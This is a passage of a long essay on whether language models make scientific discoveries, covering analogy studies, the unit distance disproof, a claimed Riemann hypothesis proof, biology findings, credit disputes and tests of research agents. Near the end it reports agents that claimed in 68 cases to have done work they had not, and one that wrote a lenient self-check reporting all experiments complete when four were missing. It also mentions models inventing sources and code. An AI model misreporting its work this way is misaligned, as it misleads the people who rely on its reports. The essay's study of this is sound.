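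Andrew Shen and colleagues went further and tried four of the ideas on existing data:

| Problem | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how differently individual cells respond to a drug | Consumers who respond differently to an economic policy | Error in the predicted spread of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 |
| Working out which cells signal to each other | A radio receiver picking a signal out of noise | Beat 14 existing methods on one of two measures |
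| Measuring how the two halves of a mouse's brain interact | Traffic in a communication network | Similar results to the published method |
| Predicting the properties of short strands of genetic material | Chess pieces, whose value depends on their square | Beat a comparable simple method in 11 of 12 tests |

These results are real, and generating the ideas costs only about two cents per problem, but they don't show that the analogies were necessary. The researchers picked one promising idea for each problem and didn't test any ideas from the ordinary prompts, though those might have worked as well. The method from economics is a mixture model, which describes a population as a blend of several groups, and statisticians use it in many fields, including biology. The prompts also contained some of the insight. The one about cells, for instance, included both the flaw in existing models, which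 predicted only the average response, and the goal of capturing the variety.

The researchers used a separate search service for these four cases because the other models had invented some of their sources and code. Inventing them is another failure of judgement, and it would waste a scientist's time even if the underlying analogy were good.

Most of the figures in the May, August and October studies depend on language models as judges, which might share the blind spots of the models they assess. In the May study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's novelty scores correlated at roughly 0.4 with those of human experts on a different set of ideas, but the experts disagreed with each other about as much as with the model. When judging how deep an analogy was, the model agreed with people only 60 per cent of the time, and the people agreed with each other slightly less often than chance. There is therefore little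 evidence that the analogies were of high quality, though the claims about variety and novelty are better supported.

In the October study, language models decided which papers were useful, and another language model then scored 81 per cent for finding them. If the models share a mistaken idea of what makes an analogy useful, that would inflate the score. But a person who checked samples of the judgements agreed with them closely (0.84 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and scientists had cited every paper the models judged useful. The March study avoided this problem by using human raters, although they were members of the public who judged consumer products.

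### Known analogies and older models

A model can also appear to find an analogy when it is only repeating one. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model that compares the brain with a computer is relying on known analogies from its training data. Similarly, a model that compares an atom to the solar system should not get credit for discovering the analogy, because it has read that comparison far more often than any student has.

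This problem could affect the four 2026 studies to different degrees. The March study used random pairs, such as a pickle and a car, so a model was unlikely to have read the whole analogy. But it could still have read about the mechanism. For the cactus backpack, for example, engineers had already studied how cactus spines collect water from fog. In the May study, a familiar solution would have counted as not new if the search for earlier papers found it.

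In the August study, Yuanhao Shen and colleagues gave models the beginnings of AnaloBench texts and asked them to complete each one. Even when given 80 per cent of each text, the best model completed only 14 per cent of the texts exactly. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the texts word for word. It doesn't show that the analogies were new to them, since a model could have read that people are like books in many different wordings.

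The October study's results are the most likely to reflect recall from training. Its test questions came from papers published between 2010 and 2025, many of which could have been in MiMo-V2.6-Pro's training data. The model might have ranked thermodynamics first because that data described how diffusion models began, without working out any correspondence. A better test would use papers published after the model's training ended, as Uzunoglu and colleagues did with new materials. Recall is less likely to explain the trained search tools' results, because none of the borrowing papers or useful papers in the test appeared in the pairs used to train them. However, the models they were built on might have been trained on some of those papers.

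GPT-3 is years older than the best current models, and the March study used models from 2024 and 2025. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra on finding analogies, though Jung and colleagues used it to write their questions. The old failures with altered alphabets are therefore weak evidence about the limits of the best current models.

Language models may keep drawing analogies from the same few domains even after they get better at mapping. In the August study, the commercial models' analogies were not clearly more varied than those of the small open models. Gemma 2, an open model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters, drew on about three domains per ten analogies, close to Grok 4.5's 3.5. A newer and larger model has probably learned about more possible sources, but these results give little reason to expect it to use more of them unless it is prompted or trained to.

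## What do discoveries made by language models show?

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had solved an 80-year-old geometry problem using tools from number theory. Three years earlier, Dwarkesh Patel had observed that language models weren't making this kind of connection. The discovery is also unusually well documented. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof, and each of the nine added comments. Several discussed why nobody had found the proof before, and ignorance of a distant field was only one of the reasons they gave.

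### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n*, because each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, a point five steps to the right is 1 away. So is a point three steps to the right and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each inner point then has 4 neighbours along the lines of the grid and 8 on diagonals. That makes 12 neighbours, or about 6*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/√65 there are 16 neighbours, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But points near the edge lose the neighbours that would fall outside the grid, and a finer grid covers a smaller area. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played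 to AI’s strengths* compares the last two spacings for a grid of 16 by 16 points:

| Spacing | Neighbours of a point far from any edge | Pairs in a grid of 256 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

Larger grids allow finer spacings. By choosing the spacing to suit *n*, Erdős obtained at least *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero because log log *n* grows without limit, but this happens very slowly. When *n* is 10^100, log log *n* is about 5.4, and when *n* is 1 followed by a million zeros, it is still only 14.7.

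Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. If he was right, the number of pairs is below *n*^1.001 once *n* is large enough, and the same holds with any positive number in place of 0.001. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Since 1984 mathematicians have known that the number of pairs cannot grow faster than *n*^(4/3), a much weaker limit than the one he conjectured.

### One prime, many choices

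The proof treats the points of the grid as *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The squared length of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², which equals (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*). Some ordinary primes split into factors of this kind. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*).

Multiplying one factor from each prime's pair gives numbers with squared length 65, which is 5 × 13. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) is 4 + 7*i*, and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) is 8 − *i*. Each further prime that splits adds another choice of two, which doubles the number of neighbours. Including 17 raises it to 32. But each new prime is larger and requires a finer spacing, so the grid needs many more points, which is why Erdős's extra exponent shrinks.

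The model found a way to get more choices without using larger primes. Gaussian integers belong to a *number field*, a system made by adding the roots of some equation to the ordinary fractions. The *degree* of the field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. It is two for *a* + *bi*, and four if we also add √5. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, a single prime can split into *f* pairs of factors, which gives *f* choices. In the number theorist Arul Shankar's summary, the model kept the primes fixed and varied the field, which is the reverse of what Erdős did.

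Leaving out some technicalities, the construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a field of degree 2*f* in which some small prime splits into *f* pairs.
2. Treat the whole numbers of this field as a grid in 2*f* dimensions.
3. By choosing one factor from each pair, build many numbers of length exactly 1.
4. Take the grid points inside a bounded region, and keep only two of each point's 2*f* coordinates, so that it becomes a point on the plane. Two grid points that differ by a number from step 3 land exactly 1 apart.

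Each time *f* goes up by one, the number of points and the number of neighbours per point each grow by a roughly constant factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are *n* = 1,000^*f* points and that each has 2^*f* neighbours on average. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about *n*^0.1 neighbours on average, and the total number of pairs grows like *n*^1.1. The exponent stays at 1.1 however large *n* gets, which Erdős's conjecture rules out.

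This could fail because, as the degree rises, the whole numbers of the field usually spread out more thinly, and many choices of factors don't correspond to an actual number. The proof therefore needs an endless sequence of fields in which both losses stay small enough. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to prove that such sequences exist. They considered the group of symmetries of the whole sequence. Suppose *d* basic symmetries, and no fewer, generate the group, and *r* equations between them define it. If *r* is at most *d*²/4, the group is infinite and the sequence never ends. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, *d* is 5 and *r* is at most 6, just under the limit of 6.25. One of the six equations makes the prime 101 split in every field.

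The model's proof showed that the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount but didn't give a value for it. The simplified version gives an excess of about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened every step and reached *n*^1.014. On a rough estimate, *n* would need about 10²¹ digits before this bound exceeded the number of pairs in a square grid. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement built in a similar way that has 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs, fewer than the 7,632 pairs in a grid of 1,296 points.

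### How the model found it

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems, so people had already chosen the question. They had also done much work to make such collections usable. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began gathering Erdős's problems on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he also worked out the most sensible version of each problem that Erdős had stated unclearly.

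The model produced the mathematics in one go. People then improved the presentation with Codex, another OpenAI tool, and two mathematicians at the company checked the argument. OpenAI later ran the problem again with different amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI's reading of the resulting chart, the model succeeded in about half of its attempts with the most computing, so the first success wasn't just luck. But OpenAI chose this problem for the repeat runs because the model had already solved it, and its announcement doesn't give the number of problems the model failed to solve. For comparison, a Google DeepMind team reported in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5 per cent.

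The model's written working suggests that a feature of the problem led it to retrieve ideas from the other field. The model wrote that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers (roots of polynomial equations), though perhaps of enormous degree. It then considered whether the enormous degree could be a source of counterexamples and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar, who read the working, says that the model had already run quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. It spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, and once it reached the crucial idea, it pursued it methodically.

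Soon afterwards Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, also disproved the conjecture when he gave it a small hint. The model evidently had the necessary knowledge and could apply it, much as most of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the fortress story once someone told them it might help. Telling a model how hard a problem is can also matter. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who solved several Erdős problems with chatbots, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier.

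### Why mathematicians had missed it

Bloom thinks a person could have found the counterexample only by meeting four conditions at once. A good mathematician had to

1. spend a lot of time on the unit distance problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said that he believed it;
3. think it worth extending Erdős's grid to other number fields, and put in the time; and
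4. know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that deals with these sequences of fields, to see that existing results would finish the job.

Only the fourth is knowledge of a distant area. The first was common. Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. The second was much rarer. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had worked on the problem a little but never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

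Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist then at the University of Toronto, came close to meeting all four. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, and he had thought of letting the degree grow. But the construction leaves many choices open, such as how large the primes and the region should be. He found it hard to keep any intuition about what would work, and he gave up without making progress. He suggests that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

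Expert knowledge might even have discouraged people. Will Sawin, who later derived the exponent 1.014, explains that the natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with some other fixed field. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so the calculation gives no reason to try fields of higher and higher degree.

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that the nine commentators could have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier, told them to look for one, and given them as much time as they later spent on the proof. This is hard to test, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. But if Wood is right, the specialists already had all the necessary knowledge between them, as medical researchers did before Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. Wood adds that nobody had a particular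 reason to assemble the group.

Daniel Litt, another of the nine, suggests two reasons why a famous problem might have a fairly short solution that nobody has found. The people working on it may believe the wrong answer, or they may not know the area that the solution comes from. He thinks both should make mathematicians somewhat uncomfortable, because they suggest that specialisation has kept mathematicians from doing good work. One would expect this from Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge. Litt also notes that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while AI systems have had their best results by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

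### Short hints and long ones

Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample. In the companion paper, he tries to work out whether his relief was justified.

His idea is to measure how hard a proof is by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Imagine a book that gives every useful hint a code in zeros and ones, with the shortest codes for the most common hints. An expert who doesn't have a hint of *k* digits can try every possible code of that length, so a rough measure of difficulty is

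2^*k* + *t*,

where *t* is the time she needs once she has the right hint. A 3-digit hint costs her at most 8 tries. A 20-digit hint costs about a million, which is hopeless for a person but perhaps not for a machine. At 40 digits, it is about a trillion.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample rather than a proof, which takes one binary digit to state. Gowers says it should count for more, since hardly anyone expected a counterexample. If mathematicians had given the idea a chance of one in a hundred, the hint would be worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 digits. A second hint would lead the expert to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. An expert might need more hints than these, but Gowers guesses that their total length is fairly short. In 2010, Larry Guth and Nets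 Katz proved a nearly complete answer to a related problem about the number of different distances. Gowers thinks their proof would need much longer hints because it involved several surprising ideas.

Gowers therefore sees two advantages for AI. It has an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics, and wasted time matters much less for it than for people. Together these make AI good at finding surprising connections, provided that the proof isn't too complex. On this view, breadth is useful mainly to a system that can make a great many failed attempts.

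### How far apart were the two fields?

OpenAI says the key ingredients came from "a very different part of mathematics", and Quanta also calls it a distant branch. Specialists in one area generally didn't know the other, but the two areas were much closer than bacteria and slot machines. Erdős had already brought number theory into the problem in 1946, with a construction that relied on the factors of Gaussian integers. Mathematicians had also used the same kind of infinite sequence of fields to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres densely in many dimensions, both of which require well-spaced grids.

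The step from Gaussian integers to larger number fields is better described as a generalisation than as a far analogy. The model replaced one part of a known construction with a more powerful part of the same type, rather than finding a similarity between quite different kinds of thing. It then used an existing theorem to show that the more powerful part exists. Dunbar might well have classed this step with a biologist's comparison between two organisms.

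If algebraic number theory counts as outside geometry, the case is good evidence for step 1 of the argument, that important discoveries have often used knowledge from outside their own field. It doesn't support the idea that a discoverer must know something about everything, because the proof uses only mathematics. The model was presumably trained on text about other subjects too, but nobody has compared it with a similar model trained only on mathematics, so we can't tell whether the other text helped.

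The connection the model made proved useful again. Within weeks, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another, related Erdős conjecture, about how quickly the sums and products of a set of numbers must grow.

### Counterexamples and the mathematician's nose

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, which Quanta attributes to Astra, then unreleased. One was the first example of a *non-sofic group*. A group is a system of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can closely imitate any finite part of it. Another result was about how many people are needed to guarantee that some three of them all have the same relationship to each other. If any two people either know each other or are strangers, six people are enough. The result shows that with *k* kinds of relationship,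 the number needed grows faster than any fixed number to the power *k*.

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, calls these results extraordinarily impressive, but points out that nearly all the most famous problems solved by language models were settled by examples or counterexamples. Besides the two above, he mentions the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomials. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude that July.

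He doesn't think models have a special talent for showing that things exist. Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes is also a claim that something exists, namely a number beyond which the rule always holds, yet nobody calls the theorem an example. Mathematicians proving a general statement also constantly have to find things, such as an intermediate property that links what they know to what they want to prove.

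Gowers suggests instead that some ways of finding examples suit a system with wide knowledge and a lot of speed, such as going through the standard examples, or picking an object at random and showing that it probably works. Other methods require a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which he calls "nose". A mathematician may leave the object almost undefined and specify it only as the proof demands, or work out why one guess failed and use that to make a better one. If a search has ten steps with ten options at each, there are 10 billion paths to check, but someone whose nose always narrows the options to the best two has only 1,024.

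His evidence that models lack nose is mostly his own experience. When he discusses open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often gets the answer that his question reduces to a narrower one. This sounds promising at first, but it can happen five times without visible progress. He suspects that models have little chance to learn nose from published proofs, because authors leave out their false starts. But he expects models to keep improving quickly, and this weakness may well be temporary. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises a news summary for making him sound much more sceptical than he was.

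Another possible reason for all the counterexamples is that people had neglected to look for them. If nearly everyone believes a conjecture, nearly everyone tries to prove it, and a system that also tries to disprove it can find what the others overlooked. This explanation fits the unit distance problem well but the non-sofic group less well, because Gowers knows of few if any experts who strongly believed that all groups are sofic, and mathematicians had already proposed several ways to construct an exception.

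Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of existing techniques to problems where experts hadn't known or tried them. The unit distance result belongs to both groups. But models don't always follow the standard approach. Physics World describes a different Erdős problem, which mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, starting from Erdős's framing in terms of probability. When Price gave it to a language model, the model took another route that led to a proof of less than a page.

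### The Riemann hypothesis

By the end of the year, the most famous results were no longer nearly all counterexamples. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and almost everyone believed it. It implies that the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

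The approach began with an analogy between polynomials and whole numbers, which behave alike in many ways. Both can be added and multiplied, and polynomials break down into irreducible polynomials as whole numbers break down into primes. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in the simpler setting of polynomials. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute himself, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He also says that Claude supplied the crucial steps and "far outpaced" him near the end.

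The most celebrated result of the year took a method from a counterpart that number theorists had studied for generations, so the analogy was a near one for anyone in the field. A person seems to have chosen it, and Claude apparently contributed most to the hard part, which was repairing the analogy where it broke down. Alpöge's account is the main evidence for who did what, and he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

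It is too early to say whether the proof meets the standard that Gowers set in August, which was a method that is new and surprising but comes to seem natural with hindsight. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands the proof. According to the same article, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that he was "super excited" but found the result slightly unsatisfying. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks that the 17 million lines almost certainly contain new links between branches of mathematics, but no one knows where.

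The year's other results vary in certainty. Pagel, working from Wikipedia with Claude's help, counts about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 claimed in 2026, all with AI. One of the 13 is a problem about when the equations of fluid flow break down, which an OpenAI model solved in 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. OpenAI has also released hundreds of smaller results, just under half of them with Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but people still have to check that it is the statement they care about.

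### Two findings about viruses

Nobody can check a biological hypothesis in an afternoon, so a model's successes in biology are harder to judge. One of the better-known cases comes from Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In early 2025 José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how the same pieces of DNA end up in very different species of bacteria. These pieces make their own shells, in which they travel between bacteria, but they need a tail from a virus to get into the next cell, and such viruses usually infect only a few kinds of bacteria.

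After about two days, the system's top suggestion was that the DNA uses tails from many different viruses. Penadés's laboratory had already reached this answer after years of work, and had confirmed by experiment that shells with borrowed tails could carry the DNA into other species. It had not yet published the result, so the system couldn't have looked it up. But a 2023 paper from the same group had described how the DNA takes tails from viruses, and the system had to connect that fact to the puzzle about species. This is close to what Swanson did with fish oil, except that all the information came from one small field and the scientists who posed the question knew it had a good answer.

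Anthropic's finding of September 2026 started from a much more open request. Its biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has repeats next to the genes for useful enzymes. Anthropic named the new system ART.

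Here a model chose what was worth a closer look, a choice people had made in advance for the Erdős problems. But the comparison with CRISPR is a near analogy that anyone working on bacterial defences would know. Experts outside Anthropic called the finding early and incremental. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing or explain exactly what happens. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic's scientists also ran laboratory experiments, but nobody has established what ART does. Earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claimed credit only for finding the pattern beside it and suggesting what that pattern might mean.

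### Whose discovery was it?

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their work. But The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had regularly used Claude for the past three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists couldn't see them. There is no established evidence that his work contributed to the discovery.

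Mestre's claim raises the separate questions of whether Claude's finding was new and whether Claude reached it independently. If his group found the pattern first, Claude added little to what people knew. It still showed that it could make such a discovery if it found the pattern independently, but only that it could remember if it had learned of the pattern from Mestre's drafts. The public record doesn't settle which happened, because Anthropic hasn't described its precise prompts and outsiders can't inspect the training data. A fair test would need a model whose training ended before the scientists entered their first result.

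Similar complaints have come from mathematics. After OpenAI's result on fluid flow, a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI for some time to work towards a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results with Alpöge on the same day. According to Hindustan Times, he accused Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI of urging him to leave Alpöge's name off the work because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the accusation "false and inflammatory".

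It can be hard to tell whether a model's ideas are original or come from published work. The unit distance proof relies on a technique that Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had developed for another purpose, and on a counting argument similar to one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Wood objects that the model's paper didn't properly cite this closely related work. If a person had left it out, she says, readers would assume that the person didn't know about it and had thought of the ideas independently. Readers can't assume this of a model that has in some sense read everything. Gowers has the same difficulty in judging whether a model has nose, since what looks like a deep new idea may come from an argument somewhere in its training data.

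Mathematicians disagree about who should get credit for the unit distance counterexample. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* reports that both Gowers and Thomas Hales regard an AI as its legitimate author. The post accepts this as a valid position but argues that reason alone can't settle the question, because authorship is a social convention and a fairly recent one. The problem of assigning credit has also largely reversed. When people first asked why chatbots had discovered nothing, a chemist might have published a chatbot's suggestion without mentioning its source, but now a company may announce an AI discovery without knowing how much of it came from a chemist.

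## Does discovery also need general agency?

Luria needed to know about more than slot machines. He decided to find out where resistant bacteria come from, carried on when his counts changed from day to day, and grew the cultures himself with skills he had learned at the bench. He also recognised that the erratic counts were the result he was looking for. A machine that had read everything Luria had read might still be unable to do any of this. If all of it takes general agency, the ability to set and pursue goals in any domain, then a discoverer has to be close to a general intelligence, though broad knowledge alone wouldn't make it one. But some of it may take only a narrower skill, and people can do some of it for the machine.

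### Choosing a problem

Battleday and Gershman's "hard problem" is coming up with the problem to solve. They point out that every first-year graduate student, not only a great scientist, faces it when deciding what to work on. The student has to settle which phenomena her theory should explain and which constraints existing knowledge puts on it. The "easy problem" is then to search for a theory that fits.

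One of their examples is the discovery of oxygen. Many chemists in the 18th century believed that a heated metal loses a substance called phlogiston and turns into a powder, its calx. In 1774 Joseph Priestley, who had earlier suggested the law of electric force, heated the calx of mercury and collected a gas. Two centuries later Rose and Langley wrote a program, STAHLp, that worked out the role of this gas from two statements:

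mercury = calx + phlogiston

calx = mercury + gas

Replacing "mercury" in the second statement with "calx + phlogiston" gives calx = calx + phlogiston + gas, so phlogiston and the gas would add up to nothing. The program treats this as an error and searches for the correction that changes its other statements least. Here it added the gas to the mercury side of the first statement, which means mercury takes in the gas as it turns into calx. Antoine Lavoisier had drawn the same conclusion in the 18th century and named the gas oxygen.

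The program needed only a few steps because its programmers had already done most of Lavoisier's work. They picked two facts out of a mass of conflicting observations. They allowed a gas to be an ingredient, although chemists in continental Europe didn't think that air combined chemically with other substances. They made the program reject any equation that leaves something equal to nothing, when many people at the time believed that substances, even diamonds, could dissipate completely.

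Today's models can at least propose experiments that nobody has specified. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven new papers on language technology and asked for five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies. Two of the six, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to run all 415 proposed experiments and got results for 412. These two models also acted as judges, along with Grok 4.7, which had proposed nothing. They rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Of all the proposals, 44 per cent matched an experiment on a list of obvious next steps, and about 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

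GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the less obvious experiments that went beyond a paper, so models differ in this skill. But models made all the judgements, and Kanke didn't compare them with human researchers. Most graduate students would probably also suggest the obvious next step if given a paper and asked for five ideas.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, automated more of the process. A coding agent started from recent technologies, looked for problems in other fields that they might solve, discarded weak candidates and asked a different model for criticism. All five runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop. Fujimura still set the research area in a sentence or two. In 13 earlier runs, changes to this description coincided with large shifts in the questions' topics.

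Models can thus choose a question within an area, which looks more like a research skill than general agency. They don't need this skill where people have left lists of problems, as Daniel Litt noted of their successes in mathematics. There is much less evidence that they can change what counts as an ingredient, as Lavoisier did.

### Persisting and starting again

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose research problems for AI agents and tested how the agents handled the rest of the work. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agents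 ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Engineering problems didn't cause the rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired computers that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments, with little human help beyond one software fix, an extra day and a request to write more clearly. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

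The agents' first ideas were good too, and resembled what the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and moved on to something less ambitious. One of the human researchers, David Africa, wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". His agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist instead of trying another approach.

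The agents showed some persistence. One revised its paper ten times while its AI reviewers kept recommending rejection. It gave up on ideas much more readily, in some cases after they had failed only one weak test. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months on the question themselves and may have preferred their own approach to it. The agents had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. When they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, though, most of the same failures appeared. That agent found better data but spent all its money in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas,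 which left little for developing one of them.

A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), points to the same conclusion. Ten scientists suggested 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 without a time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and in 68 cases the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't done.

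Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had run every experiment, but the program covered only the experiments it had scheduled. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments were missing. The same agent did no better when it ran for longer.

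The agents did better than a score of zero out of 135 suggests. GPT-6 Astra met 84 per cent of the conditions about the science and the materials it had to submit. If a project had 20 such conditions, and an agent met each with that probability independently of the others, it would meet all of them only about 3 per cent of the time (0.84²⁰). Newer models were also much more honest, with Claude Opus 5 passing about 60 per cent of the individual honesty checks and Claude Opus 5.5 passing 90 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, one of the agents tested, also assigned these scores.

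Agents may need rules more than a stronger will. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran six agents that chose their own directions and read each other's findings. They added a supervisor, another agent that made each one commit to its direction for a fixed period and almost never let it switch early. At regular intervals, the agents had to stop and consider whether a human researcher in the field would find their work important. Du and Chung gave them the questions from three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the papers' findings and turned off internet access.

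The agents recovered 62.7 per cent of the findings on average, while other research systems recovered between 14 and 21 per cent. On one question, Du and Chung also ran the agents without the supervisor and the pauses, and the share fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. The other systems managed at most 19 per cent on that question, so most of the advantage came from something else, possibly from having several agents work independently. Some of the findings may have been in the models' training data, but the other systems used many of the same models and recovered far less. A fairly simple rule seems able to supply some of the persistence that agents lack. Agents can't use the rule to recognise when an idea really is hopeless, which a good scientist also has to do.

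### Laboratories and instruments

All of these agents did research that needs only a computer. Lee and colleagues made this a condition for including a paper, and Fujimura's agent worked on a laptop. We can therefore learn very little from their results about bench chemistry or fieldwork.

Robots can already repeat a fixed kind of experiment, such as growing carbon nanotubes at different rates, but a robot built for one procedure can't switch to building a different instrument. Lavoisier's laboratory work was less predictable. When his experiments gave conflicting results, he concluded that there must be several kinds of air with different densities, and he needed new equipment to measure them.

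However, a discoverer can leave all this to others. Many theoretical physicists couldn't work safely in a laboratory, but they can still make discoveries. Similarly, Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work after Claude noticed a pattern in viral DNA. Machines would have to do such work themselves to automate science fully, but they can make discoveries without doing it if someone else is willing to.

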